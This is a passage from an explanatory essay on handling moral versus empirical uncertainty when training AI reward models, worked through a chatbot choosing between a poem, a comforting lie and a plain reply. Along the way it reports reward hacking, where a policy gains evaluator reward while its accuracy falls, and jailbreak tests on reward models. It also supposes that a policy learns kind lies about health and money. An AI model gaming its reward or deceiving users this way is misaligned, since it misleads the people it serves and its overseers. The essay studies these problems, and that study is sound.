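M's score has no noise to correct. The score of 6 is 2 points too low if the welfare theory is correct and 2 points too high if the honesty theory is. If credences of one half in each theory are well founded, these errors average to zero, so picking M for its high mean does not lead to expected disappointment.

But suppose further reflection would justify a credence of only 0.2 in the welfare theory. M's mean would then be 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8, so the score of 6 is 1.2 too high. For any output, the error is

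(credence used − credence justified) × (welfare score − honesty score),

which for M is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The first factor is the same for every output. The second is largest for outputs that sacrifice the most honesty for comfort, and optimisation will tend to find them. A policy could learn to tell kind lies about health, money and talent, all because of one mistaken credence. This too is a selection effect, but averaging over many outputs does not cancel the error, as it would with independent noise.

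An ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds cannot reveal this mistake, because the members all learn from the same votes. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this limit. If an error that all the judges share is counted as part of each output's true quality instead of as judge error, every score stays the same, so no calculation based on the scores alone can detect it. Detecting it requires outside evidence or further assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a practical case, in which a policy trained against several language-model evaluators kept gaining reward while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

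Penalizing the variance between the theories would offer some protection, but only by accident. A blunt reply that tells the father the date and price of the sale scores 4 under the welfare theory and 8 under the honesty theory. With the justified credence of 0.2 in the welfare theory, its mean score is 7.2. The cautious reward with β = 1 is 4.67 for both the blunt reply and M, which is close to the right value for M but far too low for the blunt reply.

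The derivation explains why. The imaginary opponent puts 98.2% of the weight on the honesty theory for M, and 98.2% on the welfare theory for the blunt reply. These two pessimistic assumptions contradict each other, since at most one of the theories is correct. Assuming the worst about two unrelated poems involves no contradiction, because both could be clumsy.

A pooled penalty can also be too lenient on M. If the policy gives a reply like N in a thousand conversations, and the quality of each poem is independent of the others, the average score has a variance of 4/1000, or a standard deviation of about 0.06. If it gives a reply like M each time instead, the standard deviation is still 2, because the average is 8 under the welfare theory and 4 under the honesty theory. A developer worried about a bad overall record therefore has more reason to penalise M than N. Real estimation noise averages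 out less well than in this example, because some errors, such as a reward model's bias toward long answers, affect thousands of conversations at once.

### Evidence for a single penalty

Despite these objections, a single penalty has practical advantages. The developer does not need to know where the uncertainty comes from, and the penalty works whenever high variance goes with misleading scores.

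Siththaranjan and colleagues provided early evidence for this in 2023. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each model scored a safe reply and a jailbroken one, and failed if it scored the jailbroken one higher. The cautious versions scored each reply by the 0.01-quantile of its reward distribution, the value the reward has only a 1% chance of falling below.

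| Reward model and training data | Preferred the jailbroken reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed score values, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed score values, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

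The best cautious model roughly halved the ordinary model's failure rate on the same data but was 2 points less accurate on helpfulness. A jailbroken reply is both helpful and harmful, and a low quantile gives more weight to the harm. The variance here came largely from this conflict between two standards, so the result is evidence for penalising answers like M.

The experiment compared scores for pairs of existing replies and did not train a chatbot. The helpfulness test used harmless prompts, so it does not show how many acceptable but contested answers the cautious rule would reject.

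Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines the two kinds of doubt explicitly. With the paper's settings, an action's score is

μ / (1 + σ_model + σ_human),

where μ is the average value estimate, σ_model is the standard deviation across an ensemble of value estimates, and σ_human is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. The method allows a different weight for each source, but Singha sets them equal. If the moral split in M appears as disagreement between annotators, N and M both get 6 / (1 + 2) = 2, and P gets 5.

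The main test used simulated agents on a grid with a goal worth 10 points and traps that gave 4 points but were bad under the true objective. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, the discounting agent made 274 trap visits in its last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for a standard agent, a reduction of 93.6%. On a smaller grid with one trap, the standard agent averaged 16.2 trap visits. Discounting for human disagreement alone reduced this to 9, discounting for model disagreement alone to 4, and discounting for both to about 0.

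Those results support a combined penalty, but the design of the test favoured it. The annotators were simulated, and one of them had errors with a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement was greatest where the reward was misleading. According to the paper's appendix, all three annotators' ratings were centred on the true reward, so their disagreement was rater noise. The test included no case in which annotators had different values.

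The formula also needs a meaningful zero. If μ is −6, dividing by 3 raises the score to −2, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. Singha assumes in the proofs that μ is not negative, but rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero.

Banerjee and colleagues apply the caution during training instead. Their theoretical version limits how far the policy may move from the reference policy, and a change in an answer's probability counts more toward that limit if the answer's reward has a high variance. Answers with very uncertain rewards therefore stay close to their original probabilities. They prove that, with suitably matched limits, this policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to do worse than the reference policy. The proof assumes that each estimated reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of known variance.

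An example with three possible answers, the worst of which has the most uncertain reward estimate, illustrates the benefit. In 1,000 simulations, ordinary optimisation did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware version.

The main experiments used seven pairings of three language models with different reward sources, with 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies trained for each pairing. The two methods had statistically indistinguishable average rewards, but the variance of the results was 2.5 to 9 times smaller among the variance-aware policies. The estimated risk of doing worse than the reference was also lower for these policies in every pairing. It fell from 29% to 5% with an ensemble of ten reward models, but only from 29% to 24% in two of the other pairings.

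Only the pairing with the ensemble measured estimation noise. The other six pairings used score ranges guessed by a language model. The researchers drew the training reward at random from each range and defined the true reward as its midpoint, so any disagreement counted as noise by definition. If the range for M were 4 to 8, its "true" reward would be 6 whichever moral theory was correct. The experiments therefore show that the method works well when rewards scatter around a known value, but they do not test how it performs when people disagree about the value itself.

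### The cost to contested answers

Since more ratings can settle N's quality, its deduction can be temporary. M stays at 4.67 unless the developer's credences change.

The exact formula also caps the cautious reward of contested answers. Suppose M's welfare score were 1,000 instead of 8. With β = 1, the term exp(−1000) is practically zero, so M's cautious reward is −log(½ × exp(−4)) = 4 + log 2, or about 4.69, which is still below P's 5. No welfare score, however high, could make up for M's score of 4 under the honesty theory, so that theory in effect has a veto with only half the credence. The same cap applies to N, but only while its quality is unknown.

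The developer's choice of zero for each theory's scale can change which reply counts as safe. Comparisons under each theory determine only that M is 3 points better than P for welfare and 1 point worse for honesty. If the developer treats P as the default and measures everything from it, P scores 0 and M has a cautious reward of −0.33, so P wins. If M is the default instead, M scores 0 and P gets −2.33, so M wins. M's mean is 1 point higher than P's in both cases.

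Reward models have arbitrary offsets, which cause a similar problem in ensembles by making the minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training term much like the one in *RewardUQ*. A developer could adopt a convention for moral theories too, but the choice of convention would partly determine which replies a penalty favours. The running example avoids the problem only by assuming a common scale on which P scores 5 under both theories.

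The default may be a refusal, a vague answer or whatever the reference policy already does. If the reference policy often tells kind lies, the method of Banerjee and colleagues would tend to preserve them, because a high variance discourages change in either direction. A default refusal does little harm to people who wanted to avoid a contested answer, but it doesn't help people who needed one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Mentioning the grant does more good than harm on average, because it helps a few students a great deal and only slightly inconveniences the rest. If leaving it out counts as the default, a penalty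 for variance makes the chatbot even less likely to mention it, which harms low-income students. The same penalty would protect a minority if a popular answer seriously harmed them.

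## What expected choiceworthiness says about each kind of uncertainty

The best-known rule for acting under moral uncertainty makes no deduction for variance at all. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend it as the default whenever moral theories give scores on a common scale. The rule rates an option in every combination of a moral theory and a state of the world, weights each rating by the probability of that combination, and adds up the results. The best option is the one with the highest total. Following *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, the total for an option a is

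Σ P(s and t, given a) × C(a; s, t),

where s is a state of the world, such as "the poem is touching", t is a moral theory, and C is the choiceworthiness of a in that state under that theory.

The four combinations in the running example are equally likely, so each reply's total is its mean score, which is 6 for N and M and 5 for P. If q is the probability that the poem is touching, N's total is 4 + 4q. If p is the credence in the welfare theory, M's total is 4 + 4p. Either reply beats P once its probability exceeds one quarter, whether that probability concerns poetry or ethics. The spread of the scores doesn't affect the total. If M scored 106 under the welfare theory and −94 under the honesty theory, its variance would be 10,000 and its total would still be 6.

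Most real choices mix the two kinds of doubt. In an example from the forum post *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain*, Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has a credence of 0.25 in a theory on which the harm to fish would count as −100, and 0.75 in one on which it counts for nothing. He thinks the fish curry has an 80% chance of causing that harm and the tofu curry a 10% chance. Really enjoying the meal is worth 10 under both theories, with a probability of 95% for fish and 50% for tofu. The totals are

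fish: 0.8 × 0.25 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = −10.5,

tofu: 0.1 × 0.25 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10 = 2.5.

The harm from the fish curry contributes −20. It would contribute the same if Devon were 80% sure that fish matter and only 25% sure that his purchase would hurt any.

### The argument for treating both alike

MacAskill and Ord see no reason to give up expected utility theory when the uncertainty is moral. People can sort their uncertainties in many ways, for instance into biological and non-biological questions, and nobody thinks each class needs its own decision theory. Making an exception for moral questions would be arbitrary.

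Moral uncertainty doesn't need an exception just because basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. That may make it seem odd to speak of the chance that a moral theory is true, but mathematical truths are necessary too. Someone who hasn't worked out whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 should still have a credence of about 0.1 that it is, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is.

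In MacAskill and Ord's other example, Sophie is wondering whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether she is unsure because she doesn't know what chickens can experience or because she doesn't know which experiences make a creature a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different decisions, Sophie might have to spend a good deal of effort working out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which MacAskill and Ord find bizarre.

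A developer could easily be in Sophie's position with a reply like M. A developer who worries that the lie harms the father might be unsure how he would feel if he found out, or unsure whether deception harms a person who never finds out.

It is less clear that the diagnosis would be bizarre. Robinson points out in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* that on most views the right choice depends on exactly how unsure a person is, so finding that out can already be worth some effort. Trying to learn what kind of doubt one has is not much stranger. Sophie's case therefore means that anyone who wants two rules has to justify them, but it doesn't show that two rules would be a mistake.

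### The spread that the rule ignores

One objection to the rule concerns uncertainty about non-moral facts. Suppose any reply scoring below 4.5 is impermissible. The rule prefers N to P, even though N scores below 4.5 half the time and P never does.

A more technical version of the objection treats each theory's score for an option as a random variable and considers the variance of the credence-weighted average. For N, the average is 8 if the poem is touching and 4 if it is clumsy, so the variance is 4. This is partly due to the agreement between the theories. If their verdicts on the poem were independent, the average would be 8, 6 or 4 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the variance would be 2. The rule gives N a total of 6 in both cases.

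For M, the average is ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6 with certainty, so its variance is zero. A developer who penalised this variance would penalise N but not M. But the threshold doesn't justify sparing M, because M scores 4 under the honesty theory, which is also below the threshold. The variance misses this risk because it is measured after averaging across the theories.

Defenders of the rule have several replies. One, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that expected utility theory doesn't require neutrality about risk in choiceworthiness, because utility can rise more slowly than choiceworthiness. The cautious reward from the previous section is an example. With β = 1, it ranks options exactly as expected utility does when a score r has utility −exp(−r). The cautious reward gave N and M the same value, 4.67, and ranked both behind P.

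MacAskill and Ord are also open to the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, provided that it applies to moral and empirical uncertainty alike. In this theory, a reply's value is its worst score plus the possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting it. If a cautious person's weight is the square of the probability, N is worth 4 + (½)² × (8 − 4) = 5. M is also worth 5, and all three replies tie.

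Another reply is that caution belongs in the moral theories' own ratings. If a theory treats gambling with a dying man's feelings as wrong in itself, its rating of N should already be lower, and a further deduction would count the same wrong twice. MacAskill and Ord similarly accuse critics who find the rule too demanding of double counting. They argue that how much morality can demand of people is a reason to believe or doubt particular theories, so it has already influenced the credences.

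On the first two replies, spread can matter, but N and M get the same score. The objection is therefore a reason to consider caution in general, but offers little support for being cautious only about non-moral facts.

### Whether moral doubt should count at all

Some philosophers reject this project, holding that what people ought to do depends on their evidence about ordinary facts and on the true moral principles, but not on their beliefs about which principles are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three arguments for this view.

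Brian Weatherson argues that a good person cares about things like suffering and honesty, whereas somebody who acts on credences in moral theories is moved by rightness as such, which Weatherson considers a kind of fetish. Elizabeth Harman argues that if moral beliefs determined what a person ought to do, moral ignorance would be an excuse, and that it is not one. Not knowing that a drug is poisonous can excuse a doctor, but according to Harman, not knowing that poisoning people is wrong excuses nobody. Brian Hedden thinks that nobody can compare amounts of value across moral theories in the way expected choiceworthiness requires. In *Does mite make right?*, Hedden (2016) adds that facts about the world may be impossible to know even in principle, whereas moral truths can in principle be known.

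On this view, N is worth 6 whichever theory is true, because the doubt about the poem still counts. If the welfare theory is true, M is worth 8 and is the best reply. If the honesty theory is true, M is worth 4, so N is the best reply.

The developer doesn't know which case is real. MacAskill and Ord illustrate the problem with Susan, a doctor who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100. Splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan has a credence of one half that the chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and one half that it doesn't count at all.

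| | Chimpanzee doesn't count | Chimpanzee counts fully | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the dose isn't the best option under either theory, but it comes close under both, and anything else seems reckless. On a view that ignores Susan's moral doubt, she should pick one patient, but she has no way of knowing which.

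In Weatherson's counterexample about self-interest, Bob knows he won't enjoy the art in a gallery, but he gives some credence to the idea that appreciating beauty is good for a person anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob clearly makes no mistake by walking straight home. MacAskill and Ord reply that a dull visit uses up time that Bob could enjoy elsewhere. They think that if he had two equally long routes home, he should take the one that passes great architecture. They also stress that their rule describes what a rational and conscientious person would choose. Arguments about moral duty or blame may therefore not count against it.

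Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, takes the middle position that moral uncertainty counts, but in a different way from empirical uncertainty. Many investors spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered, so they put four-fifths in bonds if the provider lists four bond funds and one share fund, and four-fifths in shares if the numbers are reversed. That looks like a plain error. But when a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations, Lloyd finds a 60–40 split of the donations reasonable, even on reflection. Lloyd concludes that a response can be irrational for one kind of uncertainty and rational for the other.

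Expected choiceworthiness almost never recommends such a split. In Lloyd's illustration, a dollar to the favoured cause is five times as good as a dollar to the other, according to each theory. If h is the percentage that goes to health, the expected total is 260 + 0.8h, which is 308 at the 60–40 split and 340 if everything goes to health. Anyone who shares Lloyd's intuition about the donor has some reason to doubt the rule, although others may suspect that the intuition is the same mistake the investors make.

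### When the two doubts are linked

The running example treats the two kinds of uncertainty as independent. Podgorski shows what can go wrong when they are not in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*.

An angel gives Heloise a box and truthfully says that opening it will be very good. She hears a squeal and realizes that the box contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She has a credence of one half in each of two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, these values are swapped. The angel knows which theory is true, so the box contains an azzip if A is true and a buzzip if B is true. In a companion case, a devil brings a box and truthfully promises something very bad.

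Heloise should obviously open the angel's box and leave the devil's shut. But suppose Theory A is true and only her uncertainty about the contents counts. She thinks an azzip and a buzzip equally likely, so opening the angel's box has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5, and she should leave it shut. Leaving it shut is dominated, because opening it is better under both theories. The calculation is the same for the devil's box, so no adjustment for risk can give the right answer for both boxes.

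Moral credences alone don't solve the problem, because a common two-step version of expected choiceworthiness also gives −0.5 for both boxes. It calculates an option's expected value under each theory, using the same probabilities for the facts each time, and then averages over the theories. Podgorski proposes using the probability of each fact given that the theory is true, which makes the angel's box worth +1 and the devil's −2. The formula at the start of this section gives the same values because it uses the joint probability of theory and state.

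A similar link could arise with reward models. Suppose an adviser whose moral judgement the developer trusts completely has chosen between M and the blunt reply from the previous section, which scores 4 under the welfare theory and 8 under the honesty theory. The developer can't see the choice, but the adviser will have chosen M if the welfare theory is true and the blunt reply if the honesty theory is true, so the chosen reply is certain to score 8. If the developer treated the choice as unrelated to the moral question, estimating the uncertainty about the choice and the moral uncertainty separately and then combining them, they would get a mean of 6 and a variance of 4 instead of the correct 8 and 0.

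Robinson answers Podgorski on behalf of those who ignore moral doubt. They can describe Heloise's choice using a different fact, that a completely reliable angel has said the result will be good. Opening the box is then worth +1, and the calculation doesn't use her credences in Theories A and B. Robinson admits that this reply, which works well for angels, is harder to apply in other cases, such as delivering an urgent message to a friend who spends Saturdays on whatever cause is truly worthiest. The messenger can only guess where the friend is by guessing which cause that is. Robinson concludes that the view can be defended even in these cases, but only by defining more carefully which doubts are relevant and which are moral.

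### Caution about one kind only

A developer might accept that both kinds of uncertainty count and still want to be more cautious about one of them. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2018) compares four versions of expected value that differ in how they treat each kind of risk. A version is neutral towards a kind of risk if it ignores the spread of possible values, and impartial if it adopts the risk attitude of the moral theories being considered.

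To see the difference, suppose the welfare and honesty theories are both risk-averse, and under each, an even chance of 8 or 4 is as good as a certain 4.67. P is worth 5 throughout.

| Attitude to empirical risk | Attitude to moral risk | N | M | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 6 | 6 | N or M |
| Impartial | Neutral | 4.67 | 6 | M |
| Neutral | Impartial | 6 | 4.67 | N |
| Impartial | Impartial | 4.67 | 4.67 | P |

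The second row shows the usual form of the rule when theories rate whole gambles. Each theory rates the poem as a gamble, and the rule averages the ratings, weighted by credence, without further caution. A natural defence is that a moral theory can cover how to gamble with people's welfare, but the welfare theory doesn't cover how to act in case it is false.

Silence on that point does not justify neutrality, however. The usual rule is not risk-averse even for someone who is certain that the correct valuation is risk-averse, as the Paris School of Economics explains in a summary of the work. The developer in the table is certain of this, yet M still gets no deduction. Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defend the approach in the last row, which follows the developer's beliefs about risk for both kinds of uncertainty.

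The third row applies caution only to moral risk, and Lloyd's paper can be used to defend this. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can rely on the law of large numbers, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Moral luck doesn't cancel out, because a theory that is right about one choice is right about every other choice of the same type.

For that reason, M was the greater risk over the thousand conversations in the previous section. If the developer applies the cautious formula with β = 1 to the average score over those conversations, the poems are worth 5.998 per conversation and the kind lies 4.67. The formula produces the pattern in the third row without a special attitude to moral risk, because the errors in M are perfectly correlated and those in N are independent. An empirical error that affected every reply would behave like M. The averaging also helps only the developer's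 overall record, not the woman with the dying father, who gets a single poem that may be clumsy.

Correlation therefore supports more caution about M in many practical settings, but neither one-sided attitude has a convincing defence as a general principle. The developer may also be unsure how much caution is right. Lloyd argues that treating both kinds of uncertainty alike then leads to a regress, and takes this as a reason to give up the analogy between them. A developer who is unsure whether to be cautious about facts is equally unsure whether to be cautious about morality, and then how to handle that second doubt, and so on.

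### What another label is worth

Even a developer who isn't risk-averse has a reason to distinguish estimation noise from moral uncertainty, because they call for different kinds of inquiry.

Suppose only P and N are available. Without further information, the developer picks N and expects a score of 6. If the developer could first learn N's true score, they would pick N when the poem is touching and P when it is clumsy. The expected score would then be ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5, so the information is worth half a point.

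Real labels are less reliable than that. If a label is right about the poem's quality 80% of the time, a favourable label raises N's mean to 7.2 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 4.8, just below P's 5. The expected result is ½ × 7.2 + ½ × 5 = 6.1. A second label with independent errors raises the expected result to 6.26, and with more labels it approaches 6.5.

If only P and M are available, settling the moral question is worth just as much. The developer would send M if the welfare theory were true and P if the honesty theory were true, for an expected result of 6.5 again. Lloyd describes a similar case with an infallible oracle. A person who finds two theories equally likely can take a compromise worth 900 under both, or pay the oracle to say which theory is true and then take an option worth 1,000 under that theory. Under the expected-choiceworthiness rule, the person should consult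 the oracle at any price below 100, and the same limit holds under Lloyd's rival theory.

But more labels of the usual kind can't replace the oracle. Unless the developer treats the raters' votes as evidence about morality, the credences stay at one half, and the labels have no value for this decision because they can't change it. Sophie therefore has a reason to find out which kind of doubt she has, even if it makes no difference to what she should eat tonight. A book on animal cognition might settle one kind but not the other.

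This matters for active learning, in which a system chooses the cases that human raters label next, often those with the highest variance. Suppose N and M both have a pooled variance of 4, and N gets the first label. If labels are 80% reliable, N's variance falls to 0.8 × 0.2 × (8 − 4)² = 2.56, whatever the label is. M's variance stays at 4 however many labels it receives, so every later label goes to M, and N never gets a second label, which would be worth 0.16 points on average.

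How serious this is depends on how the system estimates variance. If it uses a network that predicts the spread of people's judgements, it would keep sending M back to the raters. With an ensemble or a Bayesian output layer, M's variance would shrink as votes came in, so the system would waste fewer labels on it, though these methods can miss the moral split.

Even when all the variance is noise, it is an imperfect guide to the value of a label. If P scored 3 instead of 5, even a clumsy poem would beat it, so learning N's quality would not change the choice. A better strategy is to estimate how likely the next label is to change the choice and how much the change would gain.

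By that standard, moral inquiry can be worth far more than the half point it is worth in a single conversation. Labels for one poem settle only that poem's quality, while an answer to whether a kind lie can be right would apply to every reply like M. Over a thousand such conversations, that answer would be worth 500 points. To find it, the developer would have to use moral argument or ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

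## Comparing units of value between moral theories

The expected-choiceworthiness rule adds up scores from different moral theories, so a point under the welfare theory has to be worth as much as a point under the honesty theory. The running example relies on this assumption. Without it, the choice between N and M and the size of M's variance both depend on a conversion rate that neither theory provides.

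### Where a theory's numbers come from

A moral theory can give outcomes numerical scores if it ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes and its ranking meets some standard consistency conditions. How it ranks the gambles then determines the sizes of the differences between scores. Under the honesty theory, a touching poem scores 8, P scores 5 and M scores 4, so P is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1/4 chance of a touching poem and a 3/4 chance of M, because ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 4 = 5.

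Doubling the three scores and adding 100 gives 116, 110 and 108. P is still exactly as good as the same gamble, so the new numbers describe the same theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, explain that scores of this kind can all be multiplied by the same positive number, and have the same constant added, without changing what they represent. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way.

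The constant can't change which reply has the highest expected choiceworthiness, because it applies equally to every reply. It can move variance from one reply to another, as happened earlier when the default changed from P to M, but it doesn't change the differences in choiceworthiness between replies. Measuring everything from P therefore makes sense.

The multiple is harder to deal with. If we keep P at 5 under both theories and multiply every other reply's distance from P under the honesty theory by k, M scores 5 − k under that theory, a touching poem scores 5 + 3k, and a clumsy one scores 5 − k. The welfare scores don't change.

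| k | Mean of N | Mean of M | N's variance within theories | M's variance between theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 5.75 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 6.25 |

The expected-choiceworthiness rule picks M when k is ½ and N when k is 2, although neither theory's ranking of the replies or gambles has changed. The reply with the larger variance also changes, from M at k = ½ to N at k = 2. N now has a little between-theory variance (0.06 at k = ½ and 0.25 at k = 2), because its mean is no longer the same under both theories.

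N and M had identical pooled distributions only because k was 1. Using the welfare theory alone, the developer can compare the size of the doubt about the poem with the gap between M and P. To compare that doubt with the moral uncertainty about M, the developer needs a value for k.

### Common ground

One way to find k is to look for something that has the same value under both theories. The poem is a candidate because it deceives nobody, so its value under the honesty theory may depend only on the comfort it brings. If comfort matters just as much under that theory as under the other, the 4-point gap between a touching poem and a clumsy one must be the same under both, so k = 1.

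The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general form of this approach. Someone unsure whether only welfare has value, or both welfare and beauty do, can reasonably treat a unit of welfare as worth the same either way. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) argues more broadly that comparisons should rest on both the theories' scores and their content, including the claims that explain those scores.

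The philosopher Andrew Sepielli made an early proposal, which he later withdrew, that if two theories agree on the ratio between two differences in value, they also agree on the sizes of those differences. MacAskill and colleagues test this on utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, and a version of prioritarianism, which adds up the square roots of people's welfare and so gives more weight to the badly off. In their example, Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Under both theories, saving two people is twice as good as saving one. Saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism, so the proposal implies that one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If Annie and Betty are 64 instead, the gains are 9 and about 0.54, which makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 16.5 utilitarian units, so no single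 conversion rate fits both cases.

Tarsney's version relies on shared kinds of reason instead of shared ratios, and it faces a puzzle when theories overlap in a chain. Suppose one theory values pleasure and knowledge equally, unit for unit, and a second values knowledge and beauty equally. A third values a unit of beauty as much as two units of pleasure. If each good kept its worth from theory to theory, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that a good keeps its worth only by default, and that anyone who holds these three views needs some further belief to explain the change. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, since a sceptic about comparisons denies that anybody needs such beliefs.

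Theories also have limited common ground. An honesty theory that gave no weight to comfort would assign equal value to the touching poem and the clumsy one, so comparing them could not determine k.

### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to treat choiceworthiness as a real quantity, like mass. Two physical theories can assign different masses to the same object, and we can compare those masses without difficulty. On this view, two moral theories can likewise assign different degrees of choiceworthiness to the same lie, measured on a single scale that exists independently of both theories.

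They support this with pairs of theories that rank everything identically but differ in how much is at stake. Someone who used to care more about family than about strangers might come to believe that everybody matters equally. This could mean that strangers matter as much as family always did, or that family matters only as much as strangers did. Both theories recommend the same acts. But it would be fitting for the first to bring a new sense of connection with strangers, while the second might bring disappointment. It also seems that the first should carry more weight against a rival theory.

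Finding k then means deciding which of the many honesty theories, each with a different k, is most credible. MacAskill and colleagues would decide this with the ordinary methods of moral philosophy, such as consulting intuitions about cases and preferring to change one's beliefs no more than an argument requires.

Spreading credence over several values of k gives an answer, but that answer can depend on which theory's scores are rescaled. Suppose the developer thinks k is equally likely to be ½ or 2. The average is 1.25, which gives N a mean of 6.125 and M a mean of 5.875. If the developer instead fixes the honesty scores and multiplies the welfare scores by a factor equally likely to be 2 or ½, the average factor is still 1.25, but N's mean is 6.125 and M's is 6.375. The ranking reverses because the first calculation treats the honesty theory's stakes as uncertain, while the second treats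 the welfare theory's stakes as uncertain. A universal scale makes it meaningful to ask which calculation is right, but the developer still has to answer that question.

A sceptic can doubt that a moral theory has a numerical scale of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, numerical choiceworthiness may be just a convenient summary of how a theory ranks gambles. It is also unclear what evidence could favour one of two theories that agree about every possible choice.

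### Equal range and equal variance

If the theories have no common unit, a developer must still choose a reply. One approach is to make each theory's influence proportional to its credence and dependent on nothing else. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling each theory's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every theory.

This calculation uses the mean score of each reply under each theory. Under the welfare theory, P, N and M score 5, 6 and 8, a range of 3. Under the honesty theory, they score 5, 6 and 4, a range of 2. Equalising the ranges requires k = 1.5, so N gets 6.25 and M gets 5.75.

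A theory's range depends only on its highest and lowest values. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a person with 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden, and 99% in a bounded utilitarian theory whose best outcome saves 10 billion lives and whose worst forces 10 billion people into lives of agony. If the theories are scaled to have equal ranges over all possible options, a lie to a murderer at the door counts as heavily as 10 billion lives of agony, and the 1% theory determines almost every decision.

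*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) argues instead for equalising the variance of each theory's scores across options. This variance measures how widely a theory's scores spread over the whole set of options, and is different from the variance attached to a single reply's reward. The method divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that one unit is one standard deviation under every theory.

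Rescaling the theories to have equal standard deviations restrains the absolutist theory. Suppose the absolutist theory puts half of all options at the top of its scale and half at the bottom, so its standard deviation is half its range. If the utilitarian theory puts 1% of options at each extreme and the rest exactly in the middle, its standard deviation is only about 7% of its range. After rescaling, the utilitarian theory's range is about seven times the absolutist theory's.

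A geometrical argument supports choosing variance. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the decision, so the distance between a theory's scores and the nearest flat set of scores is a natural measure of its influence. With three options, the scores are the coordinates of a point in space. The welfare scores (5, 6, 8) are 2.16 from the nearest flat point, and the honesty scores (5, 6, 4) are 1.41 from theirs. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. Here k is 2.16/1.41, or about 1.53, which favours N by almost the same margin as equal range does.

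Both methods can depend on options that nobody would choose. For example, the chatbot might also be able to forge a deed showing that the orchard still belongs to the family. That option scores 6 under the welfare theory and 0 under the honesty theory.

| Replies available | k by equal range | k by equal variance | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, N, M | 1.5 | 1.53 | N |
| P, N, M, forged deed | 0.5 | 0.48 | M |

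The forgery ranks last under either method, but it stretches the honesty theory's scale so far that the kind lie looks minor. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, suggests that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. According to the post, every rescaling method depends on irrelevant alternatives if it lets no single theory dictate the choice and never picks one option when every theory prefers another.

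Setting the unit separately for each conversation can also leave the policy worse off under both theories. Suppose k is below ½ in one conversation and above 2 in the next. The policy could give up 2 points of honesty for 1 of welfare in the first, then 2 points of welfare for 1 of honesty in the second, for a net loss of one point under each theory. MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless lean towards setting the unit using only the options at hand, because nobody can survey every possible option.

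Another difficulty is deciding how much each option should count. If two wordings of the same lie counted as two options, rewording a reply would change the variance. Giving each option a weight and splitting it among the option's variants avoids this. The choice of weights can change which reply is best. With equal weights of 25%, the forged deed makes M the best reply. If the deed has a weight of 1% and the other three have 33% each, k is 1.30 and N wins by 6.15 to 5.85. A developer could weight each answer by the probability that the reference model writes it, but there is no obvious moral reason to prefer those weights.

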